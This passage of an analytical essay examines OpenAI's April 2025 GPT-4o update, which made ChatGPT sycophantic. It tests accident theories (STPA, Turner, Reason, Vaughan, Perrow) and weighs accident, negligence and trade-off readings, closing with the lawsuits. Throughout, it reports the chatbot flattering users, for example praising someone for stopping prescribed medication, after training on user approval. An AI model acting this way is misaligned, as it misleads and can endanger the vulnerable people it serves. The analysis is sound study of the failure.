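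**The users** were the people at risk, but they also had a little control over the model because their clicks helped train it. Someone who clicked thumbs-up probably thought they were rating one answer, not shaping how ChatGPT would treat everyone else. Users also had no good way of knowing that the model had changed. OpenAI admitted that it had not announced the update proactively and that its release notes had too little detail. Public complaints provided much of the information that the company's own channels should have provided.

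*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Mylius, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways a command can be unsafe. The GPT-4o case contains at least a possible example of each.

| How a command can be unsafe | Example from April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | Nobody put the launch on hold to investigate the testers' doubts |
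| Somebody gives it and it creates the hazard | OpenAI approved HH for release |
| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | OpenAI launched HH before its sycophancy tests were ready, and changed the system prompt only after two days of monitoring |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The A/B test may have been too short to show how users felt about the advice later (OpenAI has not said how long it ran) |

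A sycophancy test, the obvious remedy, would leave other faults in the control structure. It would not have given the testers any authority, and it would not catch the next unwanted trait that nobody has thought to measure. OpenAI's later models developed one such trait, a fondness for goblins. It was mostly harmless, but it supports the view that the weakness went beyond one missing test.

Kroll and colleagues describe a way to give warnings force that large internet companies already use. In Site Reliability Engineering, the discipline of keeping online services running, leaders agree in advance how much failure to accept. For example, a service that promises to work 99.9% of the time can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up this "error budget", new features have to wait. Leaders can often override the rule, but doing so is deliberately burdensome and requires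 a postmortem. A similar rule for personality would have formally backed the testers' veto that Mowshowitz proposed. Kroll and colleagues caution that the error budget works only because leaders have committed to reliability in advance.

Extra controls can also cause accidents, as Perrow warned, because each one makes the system more complex. The system prompt may be an example, if McLaughlin was right that the original one had unintended effects. Kroll and colleagues follow Leveson, who replied that a new control can help if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the whole system and keep checking it against that model. A redesign that removes the hazard is better still. In this case, that might have meant leaving users' clicks out of the reward and using them only to find conversations worth reading, although OpenAI would then have lost a signal it considers useful.

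### Objections to the control account

Some engineers may doubt that flattery belongs in this kind of analysis. A safety constraint for aircraft can be a minimum distance in metres, but "do not flatter" calls for judgment, and careful readers disagree about cases such as the user who saved a toaster. Too strict a constraint would also do harm, because the model would withhold deserved praise. Mylius replies to a related complaint, that STPA is subjective, by arguing that expert judgment may be the best method available when data are scarce and the possible harm is severe. That is a fair defence of using judgment, but it does not settle what counts as flattery.

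But OpenAI did not need an exact line in April, because many of HH's replies were nowhere near it. It could have required that ChatGPT never congratulate someone on stopping prescribed medication without suggesting that they talk to their doctor. It could also have constrained its own procedure, which is much easier to specify than flattery. Whether somebody investigated the testers' warning before launch, for example, is a yes-or-no question. Kroll and colleagues raise a more lasting worry, that an analysis replaces what people care about with a proxy, and that people more easily mistake passing the analysis for being safe when it is more detailed. OpenAI had already made much the same mistake with HH's good evaluation results.

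A second objection is that a trained model is not a fixed process with known states. Nobody can list the dispositions a language model might acquire the way an engineer can list the positions of a valve. Barrett and colleagues accept that AI does not fit older methods of hazard analysis, which assume that a system behaves predictably, does not learn and has explicitly programmed objectives. They answer that STPA was designed for systems that include people, who are also hard to predict and whose brains are also "somewhat inscrutable black boxes". A chief executive manages thousands of employees without knowing what any of them is thinking. They admit that the comparison has limits, since an AI system may differ from a person in speed and in how hard it optimises.

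Their framework covers only systems in operation and leaves out design and development, the stage at which HH became sycophantic. Mylius separates the model's workings from the system around it and applies STPA to that system. This approach can explain much of the April update, because OpenAI's teams, tests and launch decisions formed a fairly ordinary organisation that an analyst can diagram. The training process is harder to analyse, and Kroll and colleagues leave open whether STAMP needs changes for systems that people specify through examples instead of explicit rules.

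Better measurement might eventually fill that gap. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a method for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. If such measurements prove reliable for the mixture of rewards used to train a commercial chatbot, a training team could detect, before the model was finished, that a signal was encouraging flattery. The team would then have something closer to the process model that Leveson's theory requires.

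The most serious objection is that the theory fits almost any failure after the fact, because someone always had a mistaken belief and some piece of information always failed to reach them. The same method fits both a nuclear disaster and a banking crisis, which may mean that it is powerful or that it is vague. Its defenders answer that it can also find problems before a failure. Mylius cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects whose early discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This is decent evidence that the method finds real defects, although the estimate of prevented incidents was made in hindsight. Mylius does not claim that only STPA could find such problems, and Barrett and colleagues did not compare it with other methods.

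An analyst using STPA before HH's release would have asked how approving a new version could cause harm, and would quite easily have thought of a version that people like because it tells them what they want to hear. But the analyst would also have listed many other hazards, and Mylius recommends concentrating on those that matter most to the people in charge. At OpenAI, those people were more worried about malicious users than about personal advice, so they might well have put flattery near the bottom of the list.

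The control account makes one testable claim about April, that the people who approved HH had a false picture of it. If OpenAI's records show that they knew the testers' complaint was about sycophancy, understood the danger to users and launched anyway, then better feedback would not have changed their decision. An analyst could still defend the theory by counting even a deliberate gamble as a failure of control, since Mylius's examples of causal factors include conflicting goals and a miscalculation of costs and benefits. But the theory could then no longer distinguish a company that did not know what it was releasing from one that knew and accepted the risk.

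## Whether it was an accident of missed warnings and drift

Some people at OpenAI worried about flattery and emotional dependence long before HH existed. Ignorance can therefore explain the launch only if their worries did not reach the people who approved it, or did not persuade them. Perrow and Leveson focused on how a system works and who controls it, while Barry Turner, James Reason and Diane Vaughan focused more on the months or years before an accident, when somebody usually has the information that could prevent it.

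### Turner's incubation period

Turner, a sociologist at the University of Exeter, studied public inquiry reports on disasters and argued in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) that disasters have an "incubation period". An organisation starts with beliefs about what is dangerous and takes precautions to match. Events that contradict those beliefs then pile up, unnoticed or misunderstood, until an incident exposes them all at once. *Barry Turner*, a retrospective on this work, lists several reasons why people miss the signs: they hold rigid assumptions, are reluctant to fear the worst, focus on a "decoy" problem that hides a bigger one, or dismiss complaints from outsiders. Sometimes the information is too scattered for anyone to have enough of it.

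If this explains the April update, OpenAI must have overlooked or misread signs that contradicted its beliefs about danger. There were signs. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in March 2025 Altman and other leaders received an influx of emails from people who were having extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT. The senders felt that the chatbot knew them better than any human did and was revealing cosmic secrets to them. Altman forwarded the emails to some senior colleagues and asked them to investigate. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, said that this "got it on our radar" as behaviour they hadn't seen before.

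The emails were easy to misread because the people who wrote them were delighted. A product team that measured success by returning users would have counted most of them as satisfied customers. OpenAI's investigations team, meanwhile, searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Those dangers were real but took attention away from another one, which is close to what Turner meant by a decoy.

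There were older signs too. In 2020 OpenAI supplied the language model behind Replika, an app for creating chatbot friends, and many users fell in love with theirs. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the company's technology handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Staff argued over whether Replika should be allowed to use the model, and the two companies eventually stopped working together. In autumn 2024, researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study with 981 people. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely people may simply use ChatGPT more, so this doesn't show that it harmed them, but it is a good reason not to treat frequent use as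 proof of a good model, as OpenAI roughly did when it counted return visits in HH's favour.

The leadership had the emails, the safety researchers had the study, and the Model Behavior team had its own doubts about HH. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI started to connect this information only after the rollback. Nobody has reported whether the people who approved HH had seen the March emails or knew about the study, and Turner's explanation depends heavily on the answer.

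Turner's definition also limits the incubation period to events that people failed to perceive or misperceived. If the only cause of an incident was a poor response to a warning that people had recognised, Turner thought it was more likely an accident than a disaster. OpenAI says its staff had discussed the risks of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and the people who approved HH knew that some testers were uneasy. The launch of HH, taken alone, looks more like a poor response to a warning than a failure to notice one.

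The longer-running problem fits Turner's account much better. Hill and Valentino-DeVries counted almost 50 people who had a mental health crisis while talking with ChatGPT, of whom nine ended up in hospital and three died. These cases do not prove that ChatGPT caused the crises, but HH was the default model for only about four days, so it probably played a part in no more than a few. If long, validating conversations were doing harm, most of the harm came from other versions, while the company had no routine way of detecting it.

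### Reason's layers of defence

In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, Reason (1990) argued that accidents in well-defended systems need several causes, each necessary but not sufficient on its own. Many of these causes are latent failures, which Reason later called latent conditions. Reason cited an analysis of 180 nuclear industry incident reports that identified 387 root causes, only about 8% of which operators had initiated. A 1997 book by Reason on organizational accidents extended the argument to many other technologies.

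This account requires that OpenAI had several safeguards, that each had its own gap, and that closing any one gap would have stopped HH. The last condition probably holds, since OpenAI would most likely have caught HH if it had run a decent sycophancy test, given its testers a veto, or designed an A/B test that measured more than approval. Some of the gaps also affected more than sycophancy. OpenAI said it had used its newer tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress, not to block a launch.

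Reason also explains convincingly why managers trust some kinds of evidence more than others. News about production is quick and clear, and rewarding when good, while news about safety is mostly negative, irregular and often deceptive. OpenAI's managers had the results of an A/B test in which users preferred HH, and the opinion of a few experienced colleagues that it felt slightly off.

The theory fits this case less well in treating each gap as separate. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes holes that "open and close at random", and Kroll and colleagues criticise the Swiss cheese model for assuming that failure is random. At OpenAI the gaps lined up because the user-feedback signal and the A/B test both measured approval, while the safety evaluations mostly tested for misuse by malicious users. A model that had learned to please ordinary people could therefore pass all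 three.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that one faulty update in ten has a fault that users enjoy, and that each of three checks misses 90% of those updates but only 10% of updates with other faults. Each check then misses 18% of faulty updates overall. An engineer who assumed that the checks failed independently would cube 18% and expect about 1 faulty update in 170 to get through. In fact, about 1 in 14 would, and nearly all of those would have a fault that users enjoy. Adding a fourth check of the same kind would reduce this only to about 1 in 15, while adding one that missed 10% of faulty updates of either kind would reduce it to about 1 in 136.

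OpenAI's expert testers were the nearest thing it had to that last check. They did not depend on users' approval, and they did notice something. The gap in this layer was their lack of authority rather than a failure to see the danger.

The Swiss cheese picture also fits HH poorly because it treats a hazard as getting through the defences by chance. OpenAI had both trained and chosen HH partly for users' approval, which steered it towards the gap in those defences.

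In the 1998 paper on safety culture, Reason argued that only something as widespread as an organisation's culture could weaken every layer of defence at once. In the Royal Navy between the early 1860s and the late 1880s, for example, a shiny ship was the best route to promotion, so crews filed and rubbed the watertight doors until they gleamed and no longer kept water out.

Culture is a rather loose explanation for why the gaps aligned, though, because using approval twice already explains much of the alignment. It better explains why the gaps stayed open. For Reason, the crucial difference between good and bad safety cultures is how an organisation handles known weaknesses. Shortly before Barings Bank collapsed, its London managers noticed that tens of millions of pounds were unaccounted for in Singapore. The treasurer later admitted that balancing the books should have come first, but "there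 was always something else more pressing". OpenAI had discussed sycophancy, written a rule against it and begun work on tests, then released HH before the tests were ready. This is fair evidence that sycophancy was a low priority, but weaker evidence of a bad safety culture, since nobody outside the company knows how long the work had been waiting.

### Vaughan's normalization of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in its booster rockets. Vaughan, a sociologist, thought at first that NASA's "amoral, calculating managers" had ignored the rules, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. She changed her mind because of documents in the National Archives. NASA had followed its procedures consistently, and its managers believed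 the launch was safe.

Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) explains how engineers came to believe the shuttle was safe to fly despite damage to its O-rings. The O-rings had eroded on earlier flights, which the design did not allow. Engineers analysed the damage and concluded that the seals could tolerate it, so the shuttle flew again. Each safe return made the next decision to fly easier. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. In *NASA Cultures*, Vaughan (2006) described how the warnings came to seem less serious. Some were mixed, because a flight with little or no damage followed a bad one. Others were weak, because they came from circumstances that seemed unlikely to recur. Eventually the damage became so routine that engineers took it as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted.

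Vaughan named two conditions that contributed to this. Production pressure made NASA reluctant to delay flights for a problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Structural secrecy arises when an organisation's division into departments and ranks hides the seriousness of a problem from people who could intervene, even if no one deliberately conceals it.

The decision about HH resembles the one made in the last hours before the Challenger launch. Engineers advised against launching below 53°F, and the temperature at lift-off was 36°F. Engineers normally had to prove that a flight was safe, but this time managers wanted proof that it was unsafe, and the engineers did not have enough data to provide it. OpenAI's testers were in a similar position when the company asked whether it should hold back an update on their "subjective flags" alone. But nobody has shown that OpenAI previously required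 proof that a model's personality was safe, so it may not have reversed the burden of proof as the Challenger managers did.

Showing normalization would require evidence of an existing norm, earlier departures from it, and staff coming to accept those departures because nothing bad had followed. Vaughan later found the same process behind the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, after foam struck its wing.

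| | O-rings (Challenger) | Foam (Columbia) | Flattery (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written standard | The design allowed no erosion | The design allowed no foam debris | The Model Spec told models not to be sycophantic |
| How staff classed the problem | Damage within a safety margin | Maintenance, from before the first flight | Apparently tone and style |
| Earlier occurrences | Repeated, from the second flight | Repeated, from the first flight | The March version, GG; earlier ones unclear |
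| Concern in earlier years | A trail of memos | No comparable trail | Internal discussions, not published |

OpenAI's handling of flattery looks more like NASA's handling of the shuttle's foam than of its O-rings. NASA expected some damage to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles and budgeted for replacing them, so the foam damage on the first flight seemed like a repair job. OpenAI likewise seems to have treated personality as a matter of quality from the start. Neither organisation first saw the problem as a danger and then gradually stopped worrying about it.

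The GPT-4o case still differs from NASA's in an important way, because OpenAI had no launch standard for sycophancy to drift away from. NASA had a mature procedure for deciding whether a shuttle was fit to fly, and foam debris broke a design rule. OpenAI had only recently named sycophancy as something for ChatGPT to avoid, and it had no rule for what to do when the model was sycophantic, such as stopping a launch.

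GG is the best candidate for a departure that became acceptable. After withdrawing HH, OpenAI made GG the default again because going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. The company made this choice knowing that GG was too flattering, but it did so after HH had launched, so the choice can't explain that launch. A record that testers had also objected to GG, and that its quiet release made their doubts about HH easier to dismiss, would be evidence of earlier drift, but no such record is public.

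The evidence for Vaughan's two conditions is uneven. OpenAI was under commercial pressure to increase ChatGPT's use, but nobody has reported a deadline that made it impossible to delay HH. Structural secrecy may well describe what happened to the March emails and the research on emotional reliance, but not the testers' unease, which OpenAI admits it considered and overrode.

### The claim that AI companies are drifting

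Barkett and colleagues respond to the point about missing norms by arguing that, in a young industry with no mature safety standard, common practice becomes the baseline, and practices that would look deviant elsewhere "simply become the standard". They describe four mechanisms in AI companies: production pressure, structural secrecy, false assurance from prior success (treating the absence of disaster as proof of safety), and the erosion of independent oversight.

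OpenAI's record of five major GPT-4o updates in a year could easily have given false assurance, although nobody has reported that managers used it as an argument. There was little outside oversight to erode, because OpenAI wrote, ran and judged its own launch tests. Barkett and colleagues compare this arrangement to the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, where Boeing employees did much of the work that the US aviation regulator nominally oversaw. The comparison is fair, but it changes Vaughan's theory a lot, because a regulator that hands over its work has moved away from an earlier standard, while an industry without a regulator may just be immature. If weak practice counts as deviance even where no norm existed, the theory can no longer be used to distinguish a company whose standards have slipped from one that has not yet developed them.

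Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for a theory of drift is complete only after the failure it predicts. The events they cite, such as the departures of safety researchers and revisions to safety policies, are also consistent with organisations learning under difficult conditions, and they write that "consistency is not proof". They chose their three historical disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, so the cases help to show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. They also concede that engineers can inspect an O-ring and measure its erosion, while the faults of AI systems are more diffuse, and that the AI safety community is much more aware of its risks than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage.

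They suggest one partial test. A company that is learning should change its safety policies in response to new information about safety, while one that is normalizing deviance should loosen them in response to competition. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to let problems of personality, deception and reliability block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative. This was a stricter policy adopted after a safety failure, which suggests learning. But one promise doesn't establish a trend, and it isn't evidence about how OpenAI behaved in the months before April.

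### Could a more watchful organisation have avoided it?

High-reliability theorists study organisations that seldom fail, such as aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts traces the research to work with Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin at Berkeley in the mid-1980s, which Karl Weick soon joined. In *Human error*, Reason (2000) describes how these organisations follow the normal hierarchy in routine work but hand control to the experts on the spot in an emergency. They are also preoccupied with failure, and treat a small mishap as a reason to look for a fault in the whole system.

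Weick and Sutcliffe (2007), in *Managing the Unexpected*, urge other businesses to do the same. Problems are easiest to fix while they are small and hard to spot, so managers should make "strong responses to weak signals". Their main example is a fire that a crew lit in New Mexico in May 2000 to clear 300 acres of dangerous undergrowth. It escaped, burned 48,000 acres and destroyed 235 homes. The man in charge had rated the burn's complexity on the wrong scale, which someone had posted online by mistake, so the burn looked simpler than it was and the crew had too few people in reserve. OpenAI similarly misjudged HH, which it expected to be "fairly subtle", and later concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

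Deferring to the testers would probably have kept HH from the public, but it would not have been enough. ChatGPT's users would have stayed on GG, which was already too flattering, and the people who wrote to Altman in March would have kept having the same conversations. The testers' expertise was also in how a model should sound. Researchers who studied emotional reliance were better placed to judge what months of validation might do to a vulnerable person, but the launch review did not include their work. A company preoccupied with failure would have compared the testers' vague complaint with the March emails and asked whether they had a common cause.

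It is unclear how well the high-reliability model would transfer to OpenAI. An aircraft carrier's crew repeats similar operations many times and can easily tell when a plane has missed the deck. OpenAI changes its product with every update, and a user harmed by flattery may be pleased with it. The company would have to decide what counts as a failure, and look for it in conversations that seem to be going well, before its staff could be preoccupied with it. *NASA Cultures* also summarises La Porte's warning that such organisations must pursue production as seriously as safety, so OpenAI could not meet the model's standard by ceasing to release updates.

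### Hindsight and the warnings nobody counted

Anyone who searches for warnings after a failure will find some. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed current and former staff when the company was already facing wrongful death lawsuits. Krueger told them that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". This is true in general terms, but a manager in 2025 could not have used a 2020 warning about companion apps to decide which of several updates to stop.

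The theorists knew about the problem of hindsight. Turner cautioned against judging decision-makers too harshly by what became known later, and Vaughan wrote of the "luxuries of retrospection". Reason accepted that the idea of latent failures would have little value if investigators could identify them only after an accident. Perrow, quoted in *Barry Turner*, pointed out that investigators examine only systems that failed and not systems with the same characteristics that haven't failed.

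HH lacks a comparison with GPT-4o's other major updates, because OpenAI has not published how often its testers objected to them. The March emails also need to be compared with those from other months, since the chief executive of a company with hundreds of millions of users presumably gets strange emails every month. Kwon's remark that the behaviour was new suggests that the March emails stood out, but Kwon made it after the fact.

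Counting the false alarms would be difficult even with full access to OpenAI's records. If a tester had objected to GG in March, the company would probably have counted the objection as a false alarm, because GG's release caused no public outcry. Yet within weeks Altman was calling GG too flattering, and OpenAI was not searching conversations for signs of distress, which might have revealed harm sooner. Hindsight makes the warnings before a scandal look more reliable than they were, but a company that doesn't look for harm will also underrate its other warnings.

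Barkett and colleagues recommend that companies document safety objections formally and answer them in writing. Such records would allow a fairer test of whether a warning was missed. Outside readers could review every objection staff raised before each update, without knowing which update it was or what happened next. They would then say which launches they would have delayed. If they could not identify HH as one to delay, much of the case for a missed warning would rest on hindsight.

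## Whether it was an accident or a chosen trade-off

The main theories of organizational accidents describe people who did not realise what they were about to cause. But OpenAI's critics suspect that the company knew HH flattered its users and launched it because flattery brings users back. A growing number of lawsuits make a similar allegation about ChatGPT in general.

### Three readings of the launch

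The launch was an accident, negligence or a trade-off, depending on what the people who approved HH expected. In the table, "the outcome" means that ChatGPT would validate users when the facts or their own interests called for correction or doubt.

| Reading | Definition | Facts that would confirm it | Facts that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | The approvers neither intended nor expected the outcome, and a careful person in their position would not have expected it either | The testers' reports were too vague to suggest flattery, and no quick check would have revealed it | The approvers had a clear warning, or could easily have checked |
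| Negligence | The approvers did not expect the outcome but should have | A warning or an easy check was available, and they ignored or misunderstood it | They understood the danger, or no reasonable precaution would have revealed it |
| Trade-off | The approvers expected the outcome to some degree and accepted it for growth | A record from before the launch shows them acknowledging the risk and preferring the gain in use | They believed HH was safe, or would have launched it without any gain in use |

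Suppose a careful person with the same information as the approvers would have estimated a 46% chance (the figure from the earlier invented example) that HH was seriously sycophantic. If the approvers put the chance at 2%, they were negligent. If they put it at 30% and launched HH anyway to gain daily users, they made a trade-off. But if the careful person would also have said 2%, OpenAI was unlucky. Outsiders can make a decent guess at the careful person's estimate, but they know very little about the approvers'.

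Reason's idea of an organizational accident easily covers negligence, since many latent conditions are ones a manager should have foreseen. It fits a trade-off much less easily, because the defences then failed partly through someone's choice to accept the danger.

### The case that OpenAI chose growth

The argument for a trade-off starts from four premises:

1. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure of success.
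2. HH did well on that measure.
3. Staff had raised concerns about HH.
4. OpenAI launched HH anyway.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported all four premises and wrote that "performance metrics won out over vibes". But to conclude that the release was a chosen trade-off, we need a fifth premise, that the people who approved HH understood the concerns as a risk to users and thought the growth was worth it. The first four make the fifth more likely but don't establish it.

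The first premise is well supported. OpenAI adopted usage as a measure deliberately and over some internal resistance. Nick Turley, who had worked at Dropbox and Instacart, joined in the summer of 2022 to help the company develop products that would make money. OpenAI then judged its demonstrations mainly by how impressive they were. In early 2023 it hired an audience measurement firm, which it later bought, to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Turley told reporters that this was "controversial at the time" because some colleagues did not see why it mattered whether people used the product.

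OpenAI also had a financial reason to care about usage, since it needed billions of dollars from investors. But the incentive was less direct than at a social media company that sells advertising. ChatGPT's subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee, so a longer conversation uses more computing power without directly earning OpenAI anything. Still, people who use ChatGPT daily are presumably more likely to subscribe, and a growing audience impresses investors.

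The second premise is true but ambiguous. Users in the A/B test came back to HH more often, but they also preferred its responses, and that preference would have been a reason to launch it even if nobody at OpenAI had cared about growth. Nobody has published how large the gain in return visits was, or whether the approvers would have held HH back without that gain.

The staff concerns in the third premise go beyond the Model Behavior team's doubts about HH. Gretchen Krueger, the former policy researcher, said that some harm to users "was foreseen" and described how it would come about: "Training chatbots to engage with people and keep them coming back presented risks."

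Krueger's remark is strong evidence against the view that this was an accident, because it shows that people inside OpenAI could foresee this type of harm years in advance. It is weaker evidence of a chosen trade-off, because she was recalling a debate about the companion app Replika, and the people who approved HH five years later may not have known about that debate or seen its relevance. The debate also shows that employees can knowingly accept a risk for reasons other than growth, since some of Krueger's colleagues had argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted.

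In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI was facing "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo that set a goal to increase daily active users 5% by the end of the year. Hill and Valentino-DeVries learned this from four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack.

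Code Orange, the October message that set a target for daily users, is the clearest public sign that OpenAI's managers saw a conflict between making ChatGPT safer and making it popular. But it came six months after HH, the April update. In August the company had made GPT-5, a less validating model, the default, so by October it had learned that some users found such a model cold. Managers in April didn't have that experience, and may have thought that a model people liked more was simply a better model. Engineers could also pursue a target for daily users without flattery, by making ChatGPT faster or better at mathematics. Still, the message makes it harder to believe that growth was ever a minor consideration.

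### The replies

OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said that the company pays attention to whether users return because this "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". The claim is weak, because people also return to things that are bad for them, and OpenAI's own study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had found the worst average outcomes among the heaviest users. But if managers sincerely believed it, they saw no conflict between growth and users' interests, and so were not choosing to trade one for the other. On the definitions above, they would have been negligent.

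OpenAI can also point out that it decided to withdraw HH within about two days of completing the launch, although HH had beaten every other candidate in testing. A company that planned to accept flattery in exchange for growth would be unlikely to give up so soon. But a company that had accepted a moderate risk of flattery might also have withdrawn HH once public ridicule did more damage than it expected. The withdrawal therefore counts against a deliberate strategy, but only slightly against the possibility that OpenAI knowingly took a risk.

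The rollback looks more like a trade-off than the launch does. OpenAI returned to GG knowing it was too flattering, and so accepted some flattery, at least temporarily, in exchange for what Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported was better performance. Because that benefit was not growth, even the rollback only partly fits the definition.

Another reply is that expecting a warmer chatbot is very different from expecting a dangerous one. The approvers surely expected some change of tone, since the update was partly meant to make ChatGPT's personality more intuitive. They may also have expected too much praise, if they understood the testers' complaints. But no public evidence suggests that anyone expected HH to congratulate people on stopping their medication. Someone who approves an overly flattering model, expecting it to be mildly annoying, has accepted a trade-off, but a far smaller one than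 the critics have in mind.

This reply is a fair defence against the charge of a knowing trade-off, but a weaker one against the charge of negligence. A model disposed to validate people's business plans will tend to validate their other plans too. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 100,000 weekly users tells ChatGPT about a plan to stop a treatment. With 500 million weekly users, that is 5,000 people. Anyone who expected over-the-top validation should therefore have expected some of it to reach people in danger.

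### Perrow and Vaughan on knowing choices

Perrow faced the same question over the 2008 financial crisis. *A normal accident analysis of the mortgage meltdown* (2010) applied his theory to it, arguing that the financial sector was complex and tightly coupled, and that unusually high mortgage defaults set off a system accident. In *The meltdown was not an accident* (2010), a chapter in the same volume, Perrow rejected this use of the theory. He agreed that finance was complex and tightly coupled, but blamed key people who knew what great risks they were imposing on their firms, their clients and society. He wrote that complexity and coupling "only made deception easier and the consequences more extensive".

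He also rejected a cultural explanation, that bankers and regulators were victims of the ideas of their time. He thought financial elites had crafted those ideas to serve their own ends. The abstract of his Stanford talk that year, CISAC's *Markets, Information, and the Spreading of Risks* (2010), calls structure and culture "valuable but incomplete" explanations that leave out the people who made the decisions.

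Perrow later wrote in *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012) that in a normal accident, "everyone tries very hard to play safe", but the system fails anyway. The 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster did not meet this test because TEPCO, the plant's operator, eventually admitted that it had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. OpenAI would not meet it either, since it launched HH without testing for sycophancy or finding out what was bothering its testers. Perrow would probably not have called the April update a normal accident, even if OpenAI's training and release process had been as complex and tightly coupled as a reactor.

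Failing that test does not prove a trade-off, because a company can fail to play safe through carelessness. Perrow had stronger evidence that a firm knew of the danger in 2008. He noted that Goldman Sachs was betting against the loans it was selling to clients just before the collapse, which it was unlikely to do if it believed in them. Neither OpenAI's statements nor Hill and Valentino-DeVries's reporting includes comparable evidence, such as a manager privately predicting that HH would harm people.

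In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), Vaughan was more reluctant to infer a knowing choice. She described the "amoral calculator" as a manager who breaks the law when the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty, and she accepted that some cases seem to fit. Executives in a price-fixing case among makers of heavy electrical equipment said they had known their collusion was illegal and harmful. Ford documents compared the cost of redesigning the Pinto with the value of the lives that would otherwise be lost. But such evidence is rare. Vaughan cites a review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies that found a careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two.

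The Challenger launch had also looked like an amoral calculation. NASA's managers were suspected of overruling experts to protect income from frequent satellite flights, much as OpenAI's were suspected of overruling experts to protect return visits by users. Vaughan nevertheless called the launch a "mistake, not misconduct", because NASA had followed its own rules. She had more than 200,000 original documents and 9,000 pages of testimony. Outsiders have only a small fraction of that evidence about OpenAI, so they should be cautious about inferring what its managers knew from the pressure they were under and the experts they overruled.

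However, the evidence that cleared NASA's managers would do little to clear OpenAI's. Following NASA's detailed rules was a sign of good faith, but OpenAI had no launch rule for sycophancy, so its managers could have followed every procedure even if they knew that HH was dangerous.

Vaughan (2024), in *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, treats competition for scarce resources as a pressure on every organisation that changes how people interpret their work. On this view, pressure to grow could have led OpenAI to launch HH without anyone deciding that growth mattered more than safety. A product manager under pressure to increase use might find a good A/B result more convincing than a tester's unease. Such pressure does not make failure inevitable, since US air traffic control, which Vaughan compares with NASA, was just as short of money but kept its planes safe. The pressure is also a weak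 excuse for OpenAI, because its competitor Anthropic had built a sycophancy evaluation three years earlier.

Perrow would ask whether managers adopted a phrase like "healthy engagement" to justify a goal they had already chosen, while Vaughan would ask how they came to believe it. The public evidence fits negligence best. OpenAI has also more or less admitted to a trade-off in the weak sense that it knew its testers were uneasy and launched HH because users liked it. But there is no public evidence that the approvers understood the unease as a warning of harm and that they cared more about return visits than about quality when they overruled it.

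### What the lawsuits allege

In November 2025, lawyers from the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven suits in California against OpenAI and Altman, four of them on behalf of relatives of people who had died. The plaintiffs asked for a single judge to handle these suits and an earlier one by the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had killed himself after discussing suicide with ChatGPT. Their petition, included with the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to make people psychologically dependent on it, with features including a memory for intimate details, human-like mannerisms and "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions".

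On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request, which by then covered 12 cases. OpenAI had supported it, and the Raine family had opposed it. The order deals only with how the courts will manage the cases. OpenAI disputes that it caused Raine's death. Kang (2025) reports in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* that the company attributed the death in court documents to his misuse of the platform.

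In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a suit from the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had killed his mother and himself. OpenAI and the other defendants had asked him to do so because of a similar case in state court. Courthouse News reported that the judge also accused OpenAI of repeatedly misstating the law. This was another procedural ruling and did not decide whether ChatGPT was to blame.

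New York's attorney general, Letitia James, served the June 2026 subpoena on behalf of 42 states. According to Tech Times, it covered internal company policies and records on user engagement and sycophancy. A subpoena is a demand for information, so it does not show that the states had evidence of a deliberate choice. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" with the states.

On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Their main charge, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that the company made unfounded claims about the safety of its products. The states also present some models' sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* reports Arizona's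 allegation that the company designed ChatGPT to simulate compassion and prolong conversations. The article adds that OpenAI points to its safeguards and says it keeps strengthening them.

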